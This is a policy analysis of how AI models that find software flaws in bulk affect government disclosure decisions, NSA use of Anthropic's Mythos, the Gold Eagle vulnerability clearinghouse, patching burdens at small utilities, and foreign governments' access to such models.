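Both studies describe a time when finding a serious flaw took an expert weeks or months. Suppose three teams are searching a program, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of finding a given flaw. The chance that at least one finds it in a year is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%, close to RAND's rate. With 34 teams the chance is 50%, and with 200, roughly the number of organisations in Project Glasswing by June 2026, it is 98%.

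These figures may still understate the risk when the NSA has found the flaw with a commercial model, because anyone else with the same model has a good chance of finding it by searching the same code. The jump in duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger this autumn suggests that such overlap is already common in open-source software.

If a model finds a memory flaw in a common web server for a few thousand dollars, the agency should disclose it. Hospitals and ministries run the server, and the flaw probably won't stay secret for long, since other organisations are scanning the code and open-weight models may be able to find the flaw within months. The agency can also find a replacement cheaply. Secrecy could be justified for a flaw in control software that only a foreign military uses, because American companies are not scanning that code and few Americans would suffer if another state found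 the flaw. The case for secrecy is also stronger for an attack that needed months of expert work on top of what the model found.

Disclosing flaws can be worthwhile even when a program contains hundreds, because a model that finds them in bulk lets the software's maker fix many at once, as Mozilla did with 271 in a single version of Firefox. When people found flaws one at a time, it was reasonable to argue that disclosure was pointless because an attacker who lost one flaw could find another. A more practical difficulty is the shortage of maintainers that slowed Project Glasswing, because it leaves reports waiting for patches, and intruders could steal them.

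The equities process would also struggle to handle so many flaws. Mozilla's 271 fixes were about seven times the number of flaws the government disclosed in fiscal 2023. Ten agencies can't spend five days each on thousands of flaws, so they would need to decide by category. For instance, they could disclose everything a commercial model finds in widely used software unless an agency objects. Healey and Daniel (2026) agree in *After the Flood* that the process must change because of the volume of flaws found with AI.

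### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA already has a model that finds flaws in bulk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using Claude Mythos Preview and was one of the organisations with access that Anthropic had not named. In June, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, Senator Mark Warner recounted a conversation in which General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, said that Mythos had got into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours. No agency has publicly confirmed this, and Warner didn't say which systems were involved or how well they were defended. If his account is even roughly right, the NSA urgently needs the model for defence.

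It is less clear how the NSA uses Mythos against other countries. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* summarises a Financial Times story that the NSA was using the model for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt it. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) stresses that the story's sources were anonymous and that nobody had confirmed the use of Mythos in live attacks.

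A New York Times report in August, as related in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), described more limited activity. The NSA was reportedly using versions of Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Looking for weaknesses in a rival's network is preparation for breaking in, but isn't the same as doing so. The public evidence supports the claim that the NSA is exploring offensive use, but doesn't establish that it has gone further.

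The agency is also believed to have scanned Microsoft systems that the federal government uses widely, according to CPO Magazine. As with EternalBlue, the NSA could use its knowledge of any new flaw in those systems to protect the government and Microsoft's other customers, or to get into foreign networks that run the same software.

The NSA wants models from more than one company. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August. He didn't say which ones the agency uses or whether it has received any before release. Defense One explains that "access" could mean using a model on the company's computers, running a copy inside a government system, or borrowing one to test classified networks. If the model runs on the company's computers, the company may also hold records of the flaws the agency finds, which gives a thief another place to steal them from. If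 the agency runs its own copy, it has to guard the model's weights too.

A national security directive issued in June gives the NSA further reason to collect models. It tells defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay and to buy from several suppliers. The export order that month cut parts of the NSA off from Mythos 5, which showed the risk of relying on one supplier.

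Agencies can use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models as an alternative. In August the company made them available through a version of ChatGPT Enterprise that has passed FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). FedRAMP covers unclassified work, so this doesn't show whether the NSA uses OpenAI's models for espionage.

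### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The NSA was adopting Mythos while its parent, the Defense Department, was trying to stop using Anthropic's products. In contract talks early in 2026, the department demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, after the company refused the demand, the department designated it a "supply chain risk" and moved to make military contractors stop using its products too. The administration later ordered the whole government to stop using them.

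Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction that blocked parts of both measures, and the government appealed, according to Nextgov. The dispute was still going on in August, but by then the NSA had obtained exceptions that let it work with the company. Published accounts don't describe the terms of those exceptions.

Some defence officials argue that the military can't depend on a supplier that might refuse it in a crisis, which Anthropic denies it would do. Democratic principle also supports their argument, since Congress and the courts, not a company's managers, are supposed to decide what the armed forces may do. But a company is ordinarily free to decline a contract, and a customer that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. Surveillance laws also predate software that can read millions of people's messages, so "lawful" uses may include some that legislators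 never considered.

The designation is hard to defend given the NSA's behaviour. Axios points out that the military was broadening its use of Anthropic's tools while telling a court that they threatened national security. The Pentagon could reply that the danger is in depending on the company, and that a limited experiment at one agency doesn't make it dependent. But that is a reason to keep a second supplier, and doesn't explain why contractors should have to drop Claude.

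Neither of Anthropic's two limits clearly forbids hacking foreign governments, so the company's best-known conflict with the US government is about other uses of AI. The rules for offensive hacking with Mythos have received little public discussion.

### Flaws found with a company's model

No public document establishes whether the equities process covers flaws that officials find using a model a company has lent or sold them. The charter's wording suggests that it should. The process applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a newly discovered flaw that isn't public, and the charter doesn't distinguish flaws an analyst found by hand from those a model found.

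The exemptions make this less certain. If one of Anthropic's engineers at the NSA found a flaw and reported it under a confidentiality agreement, lawyers could argue that the report resembled a purchase under a non-disclosure agreement. The early-access scheme in Executive Order 14409 raises a similar problem. A developer that lends an unreleased model will want its capabilities kept secret, and an agency might extend that secrecy to flaws found with the model. There is no evidence that any agency has made either argument, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it if one had.

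The congressional intelligence committees receive a classified report each year on how many flaws agencies submitted, excluded and disclosed. They could also ask for separate figures on flaws found with commercial models, though even that may not be enough. An aide to Senator Wyden told Zetter Zero Day that the public can't see how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones or how many decisions come from appeals, and the senator's office considers the classified reports inadequate for oversight too.

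Kosiba promises a different kind of check, in which people will "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's use of AI complies with the law. That protects Americans from unlawful surveillance, but it doesn't help a hospital whose software has a flaw that the agency is lawfully keeping secret.

### Whether one agency should judge the models and use them

As director of the NSA, General Rudd decides which models count as covered frontier models. He also leads the military's hackers at Cyber Command. Before his confirmation, he told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) that he would keep a "strategic balance" between his roles.

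The main argument for this arrangement is skill. People who break into well-defended networks for a living are the best judges of whether a model can do it, and the government has few of them. A second team elsewhere would take some of them away from the first. The NSA also protects classified networks and advises the public. In October, the NSA (2026) and the civilian standards agency NIST published advice on preparing for AI-related incidents. The NSA's hackers do not always favour secrecy, either. Healey and Daniel write that NSA staff wanted to report some flaws because they were so dangerous.

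However, the NSA benefits from the models it is judging. Suppose it gets a new model 30 days before the trusted partners and finds a flaw in a widely used firewall on the third day. For the next 27 days, it may be the only organisation that both knows about the flaw and has the model used to find it. A longer delay would benefit the agency, and it may prefer partners who are unlikely to search that firewall for flaws. The agency can't order a delay, but officials help choose the partners, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

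The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic adds another conflict of interest. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, tests Anthropic's models while the Pentagon opposes the company in court, and the test is secret. If Anthropic got an unfavourable result, it couldn't easily tell whether its model or its lawsuit was responsible. A competitor that had accepted every military use might also wonder whether a favourable result was due to its model or its cooperation.

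Independent published tests would make such suspicions easier to settle, but the government's civilian testers at CAISI reportedly had orders to stop publishing. Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about the reported orders in June. The shortage of skilled people is a good reason for NSA staff to take part in testing, but not for the NSA's director to have the final decision. A civilian official could make that decision with the NSA's advice and the same classified evidence.

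The argument for letting the NSA receive powerful models is much stronger than the argument for letting it judge them. The agency has networks to defend, and rivals will use similar tools to attack those networks. But early access calls for a stricter disclosure rule. When an agency finds a flaw in widely used software with a model that others will have within weeks, it should normally tell the software's maker at once, because keeping the flaw secret would give the agency only a short advantage and leave everyone else exposed when the model comes out. Developers could make this a condition of early access, although Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon may discourage them from setting conditions.

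## Getting the capability to hospitals, banks and utilities

The NSA has hackers who can use a new model immediately, while a rural hospital may have nobody who can. Section 2 of Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that set up the government's early look at new models, is meant to help such places. It directs agencies to get security tools to small operators of critical infrastructure and to create a national clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened in July. Both measures deal mainly with finding and sorting flaws, but small operators have the most trouble fixing them.

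### What Section 2 requires

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave CISA 30 days, until 2 July, to issue directives and guidance. These had to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems and expand federal services that use AI for defence. They also had to give state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, easier access to security tools, which could include covered frontier models "where appropriate".

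The wording imposes few obligations. It doesn't require developers to sell models to utilities or require agencies to pay for them, and it lets officials decide what is appropriate. The dates are also poorly coordinated, since CISA's guidance was due a month before the deadline for deciding how capable a model must be to count as covered.

CISA issued a directive after the order. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the directive encourages civilian agencies to fix flaws in order of demonstrable risk. Private operators can copy the method but don't have to. The clearest step towards model access came from a company, Anthropic, which opened Mythos 5.2 to verified public-sector security teams on 30 November. City-owned waterworks might count as public sector, but many have no security team to verify.

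### How a flaw moves through Gold Eagle

The order put the Treasury in charge of forming the clearinghouse, in consultation with CISA, the NSA and the National Cyber Director. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July as a joint effort of the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon with unnamed open-source groups and infrastructure companies. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that Anthropic was likely to take part, and that the administration had not said which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day.

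Gold Eagle is partly a piece of software, which CISA and the Treasury launched in August, as Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reports. It works inside VINCE, an existing online system for reporting flaws that CISA sponsors and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute runs. Published descriptions of the two systems suggest this route:

1. A company, AI developer or researcher submits a flaw. Gold Eagle takes AI-generated reports in bulk. Other reports still go straight to VINCE, which also accepts anonymous ones, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.
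2. Software checks which reports look genuine, removes duplicates and ranks the rest.
3. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center choose which cases to pursue. Under CISA's usual procedure, an analyst looks for the flaw in the public catalogue and in old cases, opens a new case and asks the product's maker to confirm the flaw. A laboratory can assess the technical impact if necessary (Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026)).
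4. The maker writes a patch.
5. Gold Eagle sends confirmed information and advice about priorities to software makers, agencies and infrastructure operators.
6. Each operator decides whether and when to install the patch.

Gold Eagle has no power over the fourth and sixth steps. It coordinates repairs but can't order a company to make one. It also deals with flaws in products, so a hospital would learn that a certain infusion pump has a flaw but would still have to find out whether it owns that pump and who can reach it over the network.

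At the launch, the White House wrote that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws, but gave no figures. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive found that it was still unclear how much value the programme would create. In late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) stated an intent to modernise federal systems through a coordinated effort across government. Evidence of success would be the number of flaws that Gold Eagle routed to makers and operators then patched, and how long each step took.

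### Fifty findings at a small waterworks

James Lewis, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, met a large state's association of water utilities two years ago and thought it was "helpless". He told McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, that many of its members had about 12 employees, one of whom did cybersecurity in his spare time. This is one person's impression, but it describes a kind of operator that is rare among the partners in Project Glasswing.

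Even with enough staff, these operators can't always install patches quickly. A waterworks has to keep pumping, and a hospital can't restart a monitor while a patient depends on it. A community bank often rents its main account system and has to wait for the supplier to install the patch. The controllers that run pumps and valves are small industrial computers, and a plant may keep them for 20 years, long after the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. Some controllers execute any correctly formed command without checking who sent it.

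Suppose such a waterworks receives fifty validated findings from an outside scan, and one employee can spend eight hours a week on them. The figures below are illustrative.

The employee first has to triage the findings. They are "validated", meaning somebody has confirmed the flaws are real, but the employee still has to work out which machine each one affects, whether an outsider can reach that machine and what an intruder could do there. At half an hour each, this takes 25 hours, or about three weeks. The findings then fall into five groups.

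| Where the flaws are | Findings | What the waterworks has to do | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall and remote-access gateway | 8 | Install one update on each device | 8 |
| Office computers | 18 | Turn on automatic updates and restart | 6 |
| Control-room software | 14 | Get an approved version, test it, install it at night | 30 |
| Controllers the maker still supports | 4 | Stop one pump at a time and load new software | 20 |
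| Controllers the maker no longer supports | 6 | Block the routes to them, because no patch will come | 16 |

Much of the work on the control room is dealing with vendors. The software's maker may support it only on certain versions of Windows, so the employee can't simply install Microsoft's latest patch. The employee has to ask the maker which patches it has approved, and perhaps pay the contractor who set up the system to come back.

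The new version then needs testing. A large company would try it on a replica of the plant. The waterworks has only a spare computer, on which the employee can check that the program starts but not that the chlorine pump still responds correctly. So the employee installs the update when demand is low, with the old version ready to restore and a colleague standing by to run the pumps by hand.

The whole job takes 105 hours, or 13 weeks, not counting the wait for replies. If fifty new findings arrived every month, the employee would have time for about a third of them. The order of work therefore matters more than the total. Outsiders can directly reach only the eight flaws in the firewall and gateway. An employee who triages everything first will close those eight in the fifth week, but could close them in the first week if somebody else had already sorted the list.

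The six unsupported controllers will keep their flaws until the waterworks replaces them. Putting them on a separate network makes an attack harder, but an intruder who takes over the control-room computer could still send them commands.

### What experts expect from the clearinghouse

Most of the criticism is that few flaws will be reported to Gold Eagle. One of its tasks is to stop organisations from scanning the same software twice, but it can do that only for those that take part. Katie Moussouris, the former Microsoft strategist, told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers around the world would keep scanning whatever they wanted and reporting directly to maintainers. She thinks it is more realistic to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, expects people to use the clearinghouse for flaws that need national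 coordination, but rarely to go there first.

Even a small share of published flaws could be too many for Gold Eagle's analysts. If 5% of those published in November 2026 had gone through Gold Eagle, they would have had about 860 cases that month, or more than 40 every working day. Moussouris doubts that the CERT Coordination Center has the money for enough analysts and warns that reports could wait for weeks or months.

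A queue of unfixed flaws would also attract spies and criminals, who could steal from one database what they would otherwise have to collect from a thousand projects. Moussouris also makes this point in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, and notes that access keys to CISA's own cloud systems were in a public code repository for six months. Gold Eagle's queue would be less dangerous than the NSA's leaked tools if it held mostly descriptions of flaws rather than finished exploits.

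Companies may be reluctant to contribute. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal agency, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail on how the government would protect a company that reported a flaw in good faith, especially if the flaw had no fix. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields firms from some lawsuits and regulatory action when they share information about threats. In early September, with the act due to expire at the end of the month, the law firm Wiley suggested in its alert that participation contracts might provide some protection if the act lapsed.

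Small banks have the opposite worry, that a voluntary scheme may not stay voluntary. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) says banking regulators could start mentioning Gold Eagle in their guidance on managing flaws. At the launch, banks did not know how to join.

The Treasury's leading role puzzles many specialists. It makes some sense, because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos and the Treasury already works with them. But researchers and software makers have spent decades building trust with the CERT Coordination Center and CISA, and Moussouris sees no such relationships at the Treasury. A small hospital would have even less reason than a software maker to know anyone there.

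Alex Stamos, who organised the protest against June's export order, thinks the government needn't step in at all because the private sector is doing a great job. Three private efforts started at about the same time. As Moussouris describes them, the Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure, Chainguard's Athena organises findings, and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, sells fixes. All three could help software developers, but none of those tasks includes advising a waterworks that can't install the fix. Stamos's objection is therefore stronger for open-source code than for small operators. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies that sell software security.

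The experts see the most promise in advice to operators. The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, so it could tell makers which flaws to fix first. It could also tell operators how to reduce the danger from equipment they can't patch. When someone has written a patch for an old version of software that its maker no longer supports, Gold Eagle could let other users know. Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, thinks local governments and other small operators would benefit most, because they lack the means to investigate flaws themselves.

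People disagree on whether the clearinghouse should check reports before passing them on. Lorenc thinks the concern about AI-generated nonsense is a little outdated, since organisations have become much better at separating it from real flaws. But curl's experience with Anthropic's reports suggests that careful checking would still save some maintainers a lot of time.

Moussouris argues that at least two of the four criteria in CISA's own directive on prioritising updates depend on the organisation, so central advisers cannot set a single patching order that suits a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. For example, Gold Eagle could rate a flaw in the waterworks' controller as critical without knowing whether the controller is connected to anything.

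### CISA's cuts and the White House task force

CISA is the agency best placed to give small operators such advice, and it has been shrinking. McKay reports that it has lost about a third of its workforce under President Trump. The administration asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by $495 million, and Congress agreed to cut about $300 million. The White House has proposed $2.49 billion for fiscal 2027, which is $386 million (about 13%) less than in 2025. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council told McKay that the proposal would eliminate most or all of CISA's remaining field operations for infrastructure operators.

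In late August, less than three months after the order told CISA to expand its services, the agency stopped offering six kinds of free security assessment that its regional staff had carried out for operators. It said they were redundant. Some may well have been, but a waterworks with 12 employees can't buy a replacement as easily as a larger operator can.

The administration has started to rebuild part of what it cut. In July, the Department of Homeland Security launched ANCHOR-CI, a new partnership scheme, after scrapping earlier arrangements the previous year. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop it was an open question whether the new scheme would be an improvement. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has promised hundreds of new staff, and Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead the agency. CISA has also given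 itself a year to review its services, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Meanwhile the White House has given part of the work to the "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, which Trump announced on 4 October. Its job includes coordinating the government's dealings with critical infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society groups, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. CISA had no visible part in the force. A month later the agency was still absent from public discussion of it, and experts warned that the force could have trouble working with operators without CISA (Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

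Trump's announcement gives the force a broad purpose, to address AI's security risks while keeping the United States competitive. That explains why the White House wanted a body above any single agency, but not why CISA, which already works with operators, should have no public role in it. CISA's weakness may be part of the reason. Even before the order, Michael Daniel, the former Obama adviser, had said that the agency lacked the "bench strength" to contribute to AI policy as it normally would (Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026)). Lewis suggests another reason, that Trump blames CISA for the 2020 election, whose security the agency's first director publicly defended.

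CISA may be advising the White House task force in private. Even so, a utility manager now has to follow that task force, a Treasury-led clearinghouse and a smaller CISA, and the utility's security expert may have one day a week for all three.

### Which remedies would help

Cheaper models would remove one obstacle to getting tools, which Section 2 emphasizes most, but staff time now costs more than the model. At Mythos 5.2's current rates, reading 50 million tokens and writing 2 million costs $480, while the waterworks employee's 105 hours cost $6,300 at $60 an hour. A model could shorten the triage by explaining each finding, and could draft the letters to vendors, but it couldn't stop a pump or approve a new version of the control software. Careless scanning can also crash an old controller. The waterworks rarely has the source code of the products it uses, so their maker could do much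 more with the same model.

Grants could pay for what a model can't provide, such as a contractor's time or six new controllers. Section 2 of the order told the White House budget office to look for money in existing grant programmes for applicants developing AI tools that find flaws. That would help toolmakers but give small operators little more than a longer list of flaws. The order also expands hiring of federal cybersecurity specialists but assigns none to local operators. Grants for equipment would do more good, although a single payment wouldn't cover the updates the equipment will need over the next 20 years.

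Laws or contracts could make vendors responsible for those updates. Moussouris wants governments to consider making commercial software makers liable for flaws, and customers to write such liability into their contracts. A waterworks has little bargaining power, so a law would protect it better than a contract could. A requirement to supply patches for a product's expected life would have helped with the unsupported controllers if it had existed when the waterworks bought them. Such duties would raise prices and perhaps reduce the number of suppliers. Moussouris aims the proposal at companies, and wants the volunteers whose libraries they use to receive public money and a share of the profits from closed-source software. The vendor's duty would end once the patch was ready, and the operator would still have to install it.

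A shared defence service could start soonest. If a hundred waterworks use the same control software, one team can ask the maker once which patches it has approved, test them on a replica and send every waterworks a sorted list. In the example, the team could take over the triage and the updates to the gateway and office computers, which together take 39 of the 105 hours, and much of the testing. In August, California announced a similar AI Cyber Defense Program to help state systems and critical infrastructure find flaws, strengthen networks and respond to attacks. IAPS had proposed that developers or governments run restricted models on behalf of such defenders. Only the team needs access to the model, so there is also no need to vet every waterworks as a user.

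Such a team would hold passwords and network plans for a hundred utilities, so it would need much better security than any of them has now. It would also need people who can travel to a plant, because someone has to be at the pump when the new software starts. CISA's regional staff are the obvious starting point, but the proposed 2027 budget would cut them further.

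## Governments outside the United States

A shared defence team like the one California announced needs a powerful model, and governments outside the United States can't be sure of getting access to one. Hospitals in Leeds, Lyon and Osaka run much the same operating systems, browsers and network equipment as hospitals in Ohio. But the models best at finding flaws in that software run on the computers of American companies, which choose their own customers, and the US government can overrule their choices.

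The dependence is only partial. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a foreign hospital gets the patch too. But without access to a hacking model, the hospital's government can't search the software that only local organisations use, and it may not know about unfixed flaws that American partners have found.

Defenders who get access later have less time to patch local software before attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Japan announced its own access 56 days later. Suppose that one group of defenders gets the model on each of those dates and finds the flaws in its software the same day. If machines receive patches after a mean wait of 90 days, and attackers have a comparable model 180 days after 7 April, 14% of the early group's machines would still be exposed when attackers get it, compared with 25% of the late group's.

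The table gives the position in early June, just before the US export order.

| | Who negotiated | What they obtained | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute, with developers | Mythos Preview, by April | Voluntary testing |
| European Union | The European Commission, with Anthropic | An offer of Mythos for the EU's cybersecurity agency, around 31 May | No access until the two sides agree on safeguards |
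| Japan | The finance ministry, with the US Treasury | Mythos Preview for the government and some banks, 2 June | Private contracts with unnamed banks |
| South Korea | Companies and a state agency, with Anthropic | Mythos for three companies and the agency, by 4 June | Anthropic's rules for partners |

### Britain's testers

Britain is in the strongest position because it offers developers an assessment of their models by skilled outsiders. Leading companies have let its AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, test models before release, and the government learns early what a new model can do in an attack. Testing models doesn't secure public services, but Britain has also set up pilot schemes that use frontier AI to find and fix flaws in them.

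AI companies submit models to the UK AI Security Institute voluntarily, and in September this arrangement faltered. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and offered it only to US organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit a model on two occasions within a month.

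A short American head start is defensible, since each additional holder of an unreleased model is another place it could leak from. But excluding the institute probably added little protection, because its job is to measure models. It also risked depriving the public of information while the US government's civilian testers reportedly had orders to stop publishing.

The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that the institute would keep its early access. Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models* reports that the institute had also obtained Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had not yet released publicly because of safety concerns. In November the institute tested a pre-release version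 of GPT-6.2 Astra, so early access had resumed in practice.

Expertise may have helped Britain recover its place. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that most people he knows in technology would name Britain as the leader in testing AI. But the institute still has no right to a model that the US government wants to withhold. Meanwhile, the British government was preparing to call for international regulation and tougher security measures (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

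### The European Union's long negotiation

After the April announcement, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access to Mythos. According to The Next Web, they complained that the model had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day, but no European institution could see the findings.

OpenAI was the first to offer the EU access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, told the Commission in a letter that the company had begun contacting member states. A week earlier, Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Competition between the two companies gave the EU an alternative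 that it could not have created by itself.

Commission officials then planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). They met Anthropic on 29 May, and the company told the Commission over the following weekend that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) describes ENISA as the first EU agency to get the model.

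At that point ENISA had been invited to use the model, but the EU first had to set up a secure way of doing so, and an agency official confirmed that ENISA had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. A person close to the talks told Agence Europe, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the priority was now to agree on the conditions. It was also unsettled how much access the American company would have to EU systems, heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports. This matters because a scan of a European network could leave a list of its unfixed flaws on computers in the United States, and a thief or an American agency might want that list.

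Even a working account at ENISA would meet only a small part of the ministers' request. The agency mainly advises and coordinates, while member states and companies run the banks, hospitals and power grids. ENISA would have to scan software for them or help them get their own access. OpenAI's approach to individual member states gets closer to those operators but requires up to 27 separate arrangements.

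### Japan's agreement between finance ministries

Japan sought access to Mythos through the US Treasury. On 12 May officials of its three largest banks met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Japan, and the American side indicated it would consider their request favourably, according to *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. On 2 June Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama announced that the Japanese government and some financial institutions now had access to Mythos Preview. Japan already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

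According to the Financial Services Agency's transcript, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), the banks would contract privately with Anthropic, and the government would pay nothing. Katayama would not name the banks and did not know when testing would start. She expected specialists from outside the banks to do much of the work, because few banks write all their own software.

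Katayama described Anthropic as private "at least in principle", but she saw the government taking the lead. She thought the request had been difficult for Washington, which had to consider classified information, defence and an earlier disclosure about access for the Five Eyes. Japan is not a member of that intelligence alliance, which consists of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

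Banks were a sensible place to start because criminals mostly want money and Japanese banks constantly exchange payments with American ones. Japan's finance minister, Katayama, could also raise the matter with Treasury Secretary Bessent on the banks' behalf. Katayama said Japan had listed other critical sectors in the talks, but hospitals and waterworks had no comparable route to the Treasury.

Japan's response to the release of GPT-6 Astra in September is harder to establish. AsiaAI.FYI's *OpenAI's Astra Model Shifts Japan's AI Policy* (2026) argues that the model's Critical rating made the industry ministry want domestic AI more urgently. However, the newsletter, which its publisher drafts with AI, cites no government statement to support this.

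Over the following two months, Japan took measures that relied on closer cooperation with foreign developers. In October it legalised "active cyber defence", which allows the authorities to enter hackers' servers pre-emptively. On 6 November, after breaches at dozens of companies and agencies, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government announced an emergency package worth 10 billion yen ($63 million). ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026) describes a "top gun" team at the industry ministry that will use AI to find weaknesses and work with AI developers in friendly countries. A second team will help companies in the first hours after an attack, and a third will improve security at companies with weak defences.

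Google Cloud has offered Japanese agencies, banks and infrastructure operators early access to Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, according to Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*. Japan also intends to ask American AI companies for early data on software flaws, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. Sharing this data may be easier for the companies than giving access to a model, because they keep control of the model that found the flaws. Operators can still act on the data by starting to block the route to a vulnerable machine once they know about the flaw.

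### SK Telecom and the June order

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier and a strategic investor in Anthropic, got Mythos directly from the company. Herald Business reported that SK Telecom had earlier stepped back from joining Glasswing, then revived its bid after South Korea entered OpenAI's trusted-access programme. By 4 June it was a member, as were the chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix. The state's Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) also joined, and the science ministry planned to use it to help other Korean companies check their systems. SK Telecom said it wanted to protect networks serving tens of millions of people, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Government and Corporations Secure Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos'*.

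SK Telecom soon lost its access. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, citing a Wired investigation, reports that the White House asked Anthropic to remove the carrier over alleged ties to China, and that Anthropic complied immediately, without any threat of export controls. The carrier had seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024. The concern was apparently its parent, SK Group, whose other companies have large semiconductor and energy interests in China. SK Telecom denied any ties to China and said the anonymous claims lacked verified facts.

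Concern about the parent company doesn't explain the choice very well, because SK hynix belongs to the same group and had joined at the same time. The White House may have had unpublished evidence, or may have considered a phone network a more useful target for Chinese spies. SK Telecom's contract with Anthropic and its investment in the company gave it no standing with the officials who made the decision.

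On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. South Korea's science ministry was still asking Anthropic on 14 June what the restrictions meant, according to *美, 앤트로픽 '미토스5' 외국인 접근 제한…정부 "사실관계 파악 중"* (서, 2026). The same day, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reported calls for South Korea to build its own foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) and to use its place in the chip supply chain as leverage.

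South Korea kept working with American suppliers. On 17 June, while both models were still offline, Anthropic opened an office in Seoul and signed a memorandum of understanding with the science ministry, naming SK Telecom among its local partners. *미국 정부 앤트로픽 클로드 수출 통제 해제* (김, 2026) reports that when Washington lifted the controls after 18 days, Korean companies expected to regain access. Lifting the controls did not by itself cancel the earlier request about SK Telecom.

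The order's wording also covered British testers and Japanese banks, although it did not name Mythos Preview, the model they had obtained in the spring. ENISA had less to lose because it was still negotiating. About a week after the order, Japan published a draft revision of its national AI plan that promised closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers (Japan Herald, *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*). Officials had probably written most of it before 12 June, but they evidently did not think the order made cooperation hopeless. At the end of July, Japan adopted a policy to help public bodies and infrastructure operators detect attacks early (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan adopts cybersecurity policy for early threat detection*, 2026).

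### Ways to reduce the dependence

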